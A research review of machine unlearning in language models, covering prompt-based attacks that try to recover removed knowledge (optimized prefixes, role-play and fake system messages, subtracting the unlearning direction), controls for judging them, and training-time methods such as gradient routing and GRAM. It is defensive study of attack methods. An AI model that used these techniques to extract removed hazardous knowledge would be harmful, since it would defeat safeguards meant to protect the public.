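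REBEL's attacking model receives the correct answer along with the question. This makes sense for a developer testing whether any prompt can draw out a known secret, but a real attacker usually doesn't have the answer. The attacking model could also put hints in the prompt. The main results include no test on a model that never learned the facts, so they don't show how often hints alone would succeed.

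Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used a similar attacker to test four unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The forget set was 40 TOFU questions about two authors. A second language model wrote and revised the attack prompts, which came from eight families, such as role play and fake system messages. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

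Attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time before unlearning and between 72.8% (NPO) and 84.3% (RMU) of the time after it. Going by these rates, unlearning barely helped. But three of the four methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the benchmark's usual measure, which compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the two authors.

The low threshold probably exaggerates the leak. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the reply said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored it 0.739 and it counted as a success. In another, a correct disclosure scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate the error rate.

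Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him could easily produce the same answer from his name. Gupta and colleagues attacked the model before and after unlearning, but they did not test a model that had never learned the facts, so it is unknown how many of the successes were lucky guesses.

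### Did the prompt supply the answer?

Guessing and hinting are part of a larger objection to this kind of evidence. An optimized prompt might bring out knowledge that survived in the model, or it might supply the knowledge itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many published attacks don't show which of these happened.

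They begin with a count of bits. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, so an answer key for 55% of about 1,300 questions needs roughly

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}$$

Łucki and colleagues optimized a prefix of 100 tokens. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, or about 15 bits per token, so the prefix can carry about 1,500 bits. In principle, that is enough for the whole answer key. The prefix needs to carry even less than the full key, because a model with no knowledge already gets a quarter of the questions right.

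The prefix has room for an answer key but doesn't necessarily contain one. The search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and had no direct access to the other answers. Information about them could only have entered the prefix indirectly, for instance through the original model's internal states.

Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it had overfitted to them, and used seven questions to optimize a prefix on this copy. When they gave the original model the WMDP-Bio test questions with this prefix in front, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

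They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge into a model. But Llama-3.2-1B may already have known more biology than its score of 39.9% suggested, and the prefix may have made it better at multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, the result weakens the case against unlearning. The prefix raised accuracy by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning, so some of the 24-point rise against RMU may have had the same cause.

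Feng and colleagues also scored the attack on the RMU model by the answers the model wrote out instead of the letters it chose. With the optimized prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. An attacker needs the dangerous knowledge written out, and someone with four options to choose from already has most of the answer. The letter score may therefore be a better measure of whether traces of the knowledge remain than of what an attacker could get.

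### Controls that separate recovery from supply

A basic control is to search for a prompt using some questions and test it on others. If the prompt works on questions that the search never used, it can't just contain their answers. Łucki and colleagues mostly met this standard, since they found their prefix using six questions and it worked across more than a thousand. REBEL lacks this control by design, because it runs a separate search for every question and starts from the answer.

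Held-out questions are not enough to show that a prompt has brought back knowledge if a model can find the right answers from patterns in the benchmark. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors. Since the invented authors are unrelated, the model can't have learned these facts from its training questions and must have picked up some pattern that marks the right option. An optimized prompt could lead a model to use the same pattern.

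A better control is to run the whole attack on a model that never learned the facts. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of questions against the unlearned model and on 45% against the control. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that knowledge survived. Zhu, Liang and Wu made the same kind of comparison in their backdoor experiments.

This control is easy to obtain with TOFU, because any model that hasn't trained on the invented biographies will do. For dangerous biology, a developer would have to train a model from scratch on text that omits the topic. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) consider that prohibitively expensive for most researchers.

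Limiting the prompt's length also helps. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers fix a budget for how much information the attacker may put in, and that they use a measure from research on memorization, the adversarial compression ratio. For a text *y*, it is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|}$$

where *x\** is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce *y* exactly, and the bars count tokens. If 10 tokens bring out a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the model must have supplied most of the passage. If the shortest prompt has 60 tokens, it could simply contain the passage.

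This works well for long passages but poorly for multiple choice. A single token carries 15 bits and specifying the right letter takes only 2, so even a one-token prompt is long enough to push a model toward the answer. Picking the best of 4,220 prompts adds about 12 bits of information, so REBEL could steer a model to the right letter even if none of its prompts mentioned the answer. If a model made a new random guess for each rewording, ten prompts would produce the right letter at least once 94% of the time. These problems make REBEL's results on the biology questions much harder to interpret than its results on TOFU, where the target has to write out a fact.

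Feng and colleagues tested short attack prompts on Zephyr-7B and on versions of it unlearned with RMU and NPO, using 100 questions from each of three hazardous fields. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, the attack succeeded almost as often on the unlearned versions as on the original. When the right letter had to be the most probable of all tokens, the attack succeeded much less often on the unlearned versions. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the attack's success rate and NPO raised it, compared with the original model. Which method appears to remove more knowledge can therefore depend on the form of the question.

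The researchers regard a short prompt that brings out a long passage as strong evidence that the model still holds the passage, but they consider the length test inconclusive when there is no such prompt.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search for prompts fails to bring back removed knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, it may remain but be unreachable by any string of tokens, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some searches fail for the last reason.

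The researchers used representation misdirection to produce several versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Some versions push the internal state toward a chosen vector, which can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness. Others remove the part of the state that lies along a concept's vector. The attacker had the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, knew part of the forget set, and optimized a prefix of over 100 tokens through 1,500 steps of search on five questions. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 63.9%.

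| Version | Plain questions | Optimized prefix | Fine-tuning on 5 texts | Removing the unlearning direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a random vector | 26.8% | 30.1% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Toward "truthful" | 29.7% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Toward "positive sentiment" | 26.5% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 63.8% |
| Toward "refusal" | 26.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| "Truthful" removed | 39.8% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 54.4% |
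| "Refusal" removed | 48.3% | 39.0% | 61.5% | 60.6% |

The last column comes from an attack that doesn't change the weights. It computes the average difference between the internal states of the unlearned and original models, then subtracts that direction while the unlearned model runs. In the versions pushed toward a vector, this restored accuracy almost to the original level, so the knowledge was still there. The prefix search mostly failed to recover it, and in one case the prefix made accuracy lower than it was with no attack.

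Dang and colleagues argue that GCG struggles because the gradients it uses to shortlist tokens are uninformative. Suppose that unlearning adds a vector 20 times as long as the signal that normally carries the answer. Layer normalization then divides everything by a factor about 20 times larger, so a token change that once moved the right answer's logit by 1 now moves it by about 0.05. The search can hardly tell good tokens from bad ones, which makes this a form of gradient masking.

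Łucki and colleagues attacked the same base model, which had also unlearned by being pushed toward a random vector, and their prefix reached 53.9%. Dang and colleagues reached 30.1% with a version of the same attack. The gap may come from differences in the details of the unlearning methods or from how each team ran the search. A developer who saw only the 30.1% could easily have concluded that the knowledge could not be recovered.

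Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the topics to forget. On Llama-3-8B, GCG recovered nothing under any of the methods. This result may reflect how hard Llama-3-8B is to attack with GCG, since the same attack did better on other models and such different methods are unlikely to have all erased the knowledge perfectly.

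Peleg and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge without an attack by comparing the model's internal state on a question with its state when the identifying names were replaced. Across many questions, these differences tend to point the same way if the model knows the topic and scatter if the topic is invented. This separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried. After removal by gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones at all, but the pattern in its internal states had hardly changed.

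The pattern is indirect evidence, because a model could still know what Harry Potter is after losing particular facts about the books. But it does give a reason to distrust the zeros. A tester could also check the search itself by running it on a model that has the knowledge but was trained to refuse, such as the DPO version of Zephyr. If the search fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

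A failed gradient search should be somewhat more informative on a pruned model than on one altered by representation misdirection, because pruning doesn't add a large vector that obscures the signal. The search would still miss any surviving component that stays at zero until the text changes a lot.

### Searches against deleted or disabled neurons

There is no such attack on a selectively pruned language model to draw on, so the closest evidence comes from an image generator and from a language model designed for removal from the start.

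Image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, and developers have tried to stop this by pruning the parts responsible. *Finding DoRI* (2025) tested two such methods, one based on WANDA, the general pruning rule that Hasan and colleagues applied to jailbreaks. The researchers optimized the vectors that the generator normally computes from a caption, and the pruned models produced the memorized pictures again. For one picture, they started from 100 random points and optimized each for 50 steps. Vectors from all over the space could bring the picture back, so the search didn't have to begin near the original caption.

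This shows that pruning can block the usual route to a memory and leave others open. It is weaker evidence about typed prompts, because an attacker who writes text can't set those vectors freely. The objection about supplied information is also stronger here, since a freely chosen vector can carry far more information than a few words. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, warns that such attacks can make a model produce things it never saw in training.

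Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a language model. They trained the model with a pool of extra neurons, only a small subset of which is active for text from any one source, so facts found only in that source tend to collect in its subset. To make the model forget a source, they switch off its subset. They report that with the neurons for the Harry Potter books off, the model resisted adversarial extraction, meaning attacks that try to draw out the removed knowledge. This is the best sign so far that disabling neurons can keep knowledge from an attacker. But the test covered only one topic, and training had already gathered the knowledge into known neurons. A defender who prunes an ordinary model has to find the neurons that hold the knowledge after training and may miss some.

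## Why is knowledge hard to cut out, and can training make it removable?

Selective pruning works only if the defender can find the neurons that hold the unwanted knowledge. Researchers can estimate where a model stores a fact, but these estimates have been poor guides to where a defender should intervene.

### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Causal tracing is a common way to locate a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, so that the model can no longer answer. The researcher then copies some of the original internal values, *v*, back into the noisy run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

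$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}, v) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})}{p(\text{answer}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})}$$

With this prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one layer's values raised the probability to 0.46, that layer's tracing effect would be about 0.5.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing effect shows where to change a fact. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, then edited them with ROME, a method that alters the weights of one feed-forward layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best in layers with a large tracing effect.

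At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation with other editing methods, whose success varied more, and when the goal was to erase the fact instead of replacing it.

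Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several other layers have written into the residual stream. A defender can therefore make a fact disappear from the output by changing a layer that never stored it. They edited weights rather than deleting neurons, so their experiments don't test pruning directly.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead proposes editing the feed-forward layers that look up a fact. Later components carry the fact to the output, but if a defender disables only those, the fact is still in the residual stream, and an attacker might find another way to extract it.

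It is hard to check whether any method changes the right weights, because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store certain facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the weights in most layers, while ordinary text could update every weight.

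The researchers then used three unlearning methods to remove some of these details, and measured with AUC how well the changes singled out the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, barely better than chance. A method that was given the addresses' location in the model reached 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well.

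The difference mattered more when the researchers retrained the models on other people's details and then prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person. Models unlearned with the method that was given the location leaked the fewest email addresses. But SimNPO was just as resistant for phone and driver's license numbers, so missing the right weights did not always make the knowledge easier to recover. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not keep a memory in a small, separate set of weights, and they cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found no causal link between targeting the weights that localization methods select and how well unlearning works.

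A fact can also be hard to remove because it shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, holding the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three, models whose representations overlapped less gave a better trade-off between forgetting the target knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

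### Neurons that learn to hide an answer

Unlearning can change a model's output without weakening the neurons that carry the answer. *Erase or Hide?* shows this by estimating each neuron's influence on the right answer before and after unlearning, as its activation times the gradient. Erasing a fact should reduce the positive influences. In Llama-3.2-3B, most methods increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The neurons that newly suppressed the answer were mainly among the query and key values of the attention layers, where they could stop one token from attending to another.

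To see whether the facts were still there, the researchers retrained each model on 10% of the forgotten facts about celebrities and tested it on others. Separately, they retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. Accuracy was 0% before retraining because they tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly.

| Unlearning method, Llama-3.2-3B | After retraining on 10% of the facts | After retraining on ordinary instructions |
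|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% |

The questions had three options, so a model that guessed again would get about a third right. The high figures in the first column are good evidence that knowledge survived, but none in the second column is better than chance. Ordinary instructions had a clearer effect on a Qwen model that had unlearned by gradient ascent, raising its accuracy to 64%.

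The researchers' proposed method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever negative influence grows, which pushes training to weaken the neurons that carry the fact. SSIUU also preserved slightly more of Llama's other knowledge than gradient difference did (85% accuracy compared with 81%). A defender who deletes neurons could create suppressing neurons by retraining the model afterward to repair the damage, though the deletion itself does not create them.

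### Erased rules in a network with readable weights

In a small enough network, researchers can inspect the weights directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on sets of logical rules. A network might have 16 yes-or-no inputs and four rules, each requiring four particular inputs to be "yes". The network has to answer "yes" if any rule holds. In the trained network, some neurons detect particular rules, and others cancel false alarms.

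The researchers erased one rule in three ways. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the rule. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the rule and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using no examples of the rule. The researchers then retrained each network and counted the epochs (passes through the data) it took to recognize the erased rule 80% of the time.

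| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased rule | Retrained only on the other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, but 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, but 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | every run failed |

The epoch counts are medians, and a run counted as a failure if it took more than 60 epochs. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had hardly changed the direction of the weights that encoded the rule, so a small weight change in the right direction restored the rule. After task-vector erasure, retraining moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as erasure had, even when the training data left out the erased rule. Distillation produced a new network with a different encoding, and training on the other rules never restored the missing one.

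These networks are tiny and process no text, so the recovery times are weak evidence about language models. But the results show that a network can fail every test of a rule while its weights still encode nearly all of it.

Deleting neurons goes further because it removes their weights altogether. But *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lo and colleagues (2024), which found that models pruned to remove a concept could relearn it very quickly. The remaining neurons evidently had spare capacity to represent the concept. Relearning it took further training that changed the weights, so the study doesn't show that a prompt could have restored it.

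### Leaving the text out of training

The distillation result suggests keeping the model from learning the knowledge in the first place. Data filtering does this by excluding text about the unwanted topic from the training set. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times more robust to adversarial retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training.

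Deciding what to exclude from the training data is difficult. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier that caught 98% of the documents about hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would discard less useful text but miss more hazardous documents.

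Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents can reduce this loss. *DETER* (2026) reports that token-level filtering gives a better trade-off, works better in larger models, and tolerates some labeling errors if pretraining uses enough computation. *DETER* itself studies whether developers can use the excluded text during pretraining to make the topic harder to learn later.

Filtering also forces a developer to train a separate model for each group of users allowed access to different knowledge, such as one for virologists and another for anonymous users. Gradient routing is meant to produce both from one training run by controlling where the model stores its knowledge of virology.

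### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, the error on each piece of text produces a gradient for every weight, and the optimizer adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these gradients depending on the text. If *a* is the output of some part of the network and *m* is a mask that depends on the training example, the network passes on

$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stop}(a)$$

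where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals *a*, so the mask doesn't change what the network computes. It changes only how much that part learns from the example, from normal learning at *m* = 1 to none at *m* = 0.

To make a topic removable, Cloud and colleagues first add new neurons to some layers. When training on selected tokens about the topic, they let the new neurons learn normally but slow, stop or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers. Afterward, they delete the new neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

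The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, which they tried to make forget forests and trees. When every forest story was labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after accounting for the general damage. When some forest stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model became worse at other stories in proportion to the amount of text routed.

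Gradient routing can beat filtering with the same labels, which Cloud and colleagues explain by what they call absorption. The new neurons learn about forests from the labeled stories and then also respond to unlabeled forest stories. This already reduces the error on those stories, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with that dimension too.

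A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters removed knowledge less cleanly. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss, the average negative log-probability of the right token, by 1.69 on hazardous biology text. The loss rose more on ordinary web text, by 1.94, so the neurons also helped predict general text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology documents, the remaining increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text. These are equivalent to lowering the probability of a typical right token by about 17% and 3%. The removal affected biology more, but the model kept much of its ability to predict biology text.

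### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that text on the topic updates only a designated set of weights. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, and treat the training text in three ways:

| Training text | While the model reads it | Designated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
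| Labeled as the unwanted topic | Everything runs | Updated | Not updated |
| Unlabeled | Everything runs | Updated | Updated |
| Labeled as safe | Designated weights set to zero | Not updated | Updated |

Training on safe text with the designated weights set to zero teaches the rest of the model to work without them. When training ends, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The designated part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The researchers compared this method with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

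As intended, the masked model predicted biology text less well than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than the weakly filtered one. Its general knowledge was also slightly weaker, and making up the loss would have taken about 5% to 6% more training computation.

To measure how hard it was to restore the biology, the researchers retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology for a model that had unlearned with RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or selective masking. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models needed about two-thirds of that amount. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its weaker general ability. In the later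 stages of retraining, it recovered about as fast as a weakly filtered model with equal general ability.

Unlabeled text on the topic is the main way that knowledge can leak into the rest of the model, because such text updates all the weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this leak in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 tokens of it:

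$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With filtering, the leakage would be 1, since the model would learn normally from all the Spanish text that the filter missed. The masked model leaked less because unlabeled Spanish mostly changed the designated weights, as the absorption explanation predicts. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, the masked model was somewhat worse at English. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

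Leakage measures average performance across a whole language, so it can be low even if the remaining weights learned a particular fact from one mislabeled document. That would matter more when removing a dangerous recipe than when removing Spanish.

### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled this approach up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each topic that a developer may want to remove. If *E*₁ is the ordinary feed-forward part and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, the layer's output is

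$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *m*₁ is always 1, and each of the others is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. On a virology paper, the ordinary part and the virology module both run, and training always updates the module. In the test with realistic data, it updated the shared weights as well half of the time. General text always updates the shared weights, and one time in five it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

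The researchers score a removal by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the topic as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ideal ratio is zero, but it can't be reached in practice because a model that can predict ordinary English can already predict much of a virology paper.

With 800 million parameters and complete labels, GRAM nearly matched separately filtered models in both what it removed and what it kept. When half the training data was unlabeled, GRAM's ratio on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed the topics more thoroughly, with little effect on general ability. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model predicts virology text mostly through general language skill, which no filter can remove.

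Training a model on filtered data and then adding a small trainable adapter for each topic worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. However, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at the same time, while GRAM's modules did not.

To test how easily the knowledge returns, the researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed topic. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, and much better than an unlearning method applied after training, whose effect mostly disappeared. Resistance increased with model size, but the attack used the same amount of text for every size, so it was a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The researchers also ran the tests on the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

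The results also come from models that had not yet gone through instruction tuning or safety training, and that further training might spread knowledge out of the modules. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the company AE Studio, calls the results preliminary. It has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

No published experiment appears to have tested gradient routing, selective masking or GRAM against optimized prompts. The closest is the Harry Potter experiment by Ghosal and colleagues. The robustness tests for these three methods all used retraining, which is usually a more powerful attack than a prompt because it can change any weight, so slow recovery is a good sign. But these tests measured average loss on a topic, while a prompt has to recover only one fact. Another concern is that GRAM's shared weights learn directly from half of the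 labeled text.

### Rebuilding or supplying what is missing

A model may be able to infer a removed fact from others it retains. If a defender removes every trace of the sport Honus Wagner played, but the model retains the fact that he was a shortstop, it can still infer baseball. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about biological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build them is part of general biology, and removing all of that knowledge would make the model useless for biology.

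Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied how links between facts affect what leaks after unlearning. They worked with four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two topics, Harry Potter and US senators. For each topic they drew a graph that connects people and things mentioned together, and scored each prompt by the names in it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

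Here freq is how often the prompt mentions a name, and hops is that name's distance on the graph from the nearest central character. A prompt that mentions one central character and one character two hops away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

The researchers then rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more related characters or bills without changing the question. This raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% in a model trained to unlearn the facts by giving generic continuations instead. In a model trained with gradient ascent to make the facts less probable, the share fell from 13% to 4%. If the added names had merely given the answer away, they should have helped in both cases. They may instead have made stored facts easier to retrieve in the first model and triggered learned suppression more strongly in the second. Neither method deletes components, so these figures don't show how well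 adding names would work after a deletion.

A removal that works today could become less useful as models become more capable, because they should be better at inferring the missing knowledge. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, written by GRAM's developers, raises this problem and also considers models that keep learning after release.

An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models have proved vulnerable to this, and they expect their own method to be vulnerable too. The attacker must already have the information, so the model can only help explain or apply it. But if the model can search the web, the results may supply what the developer removed, even to an attacker who didn't know it.
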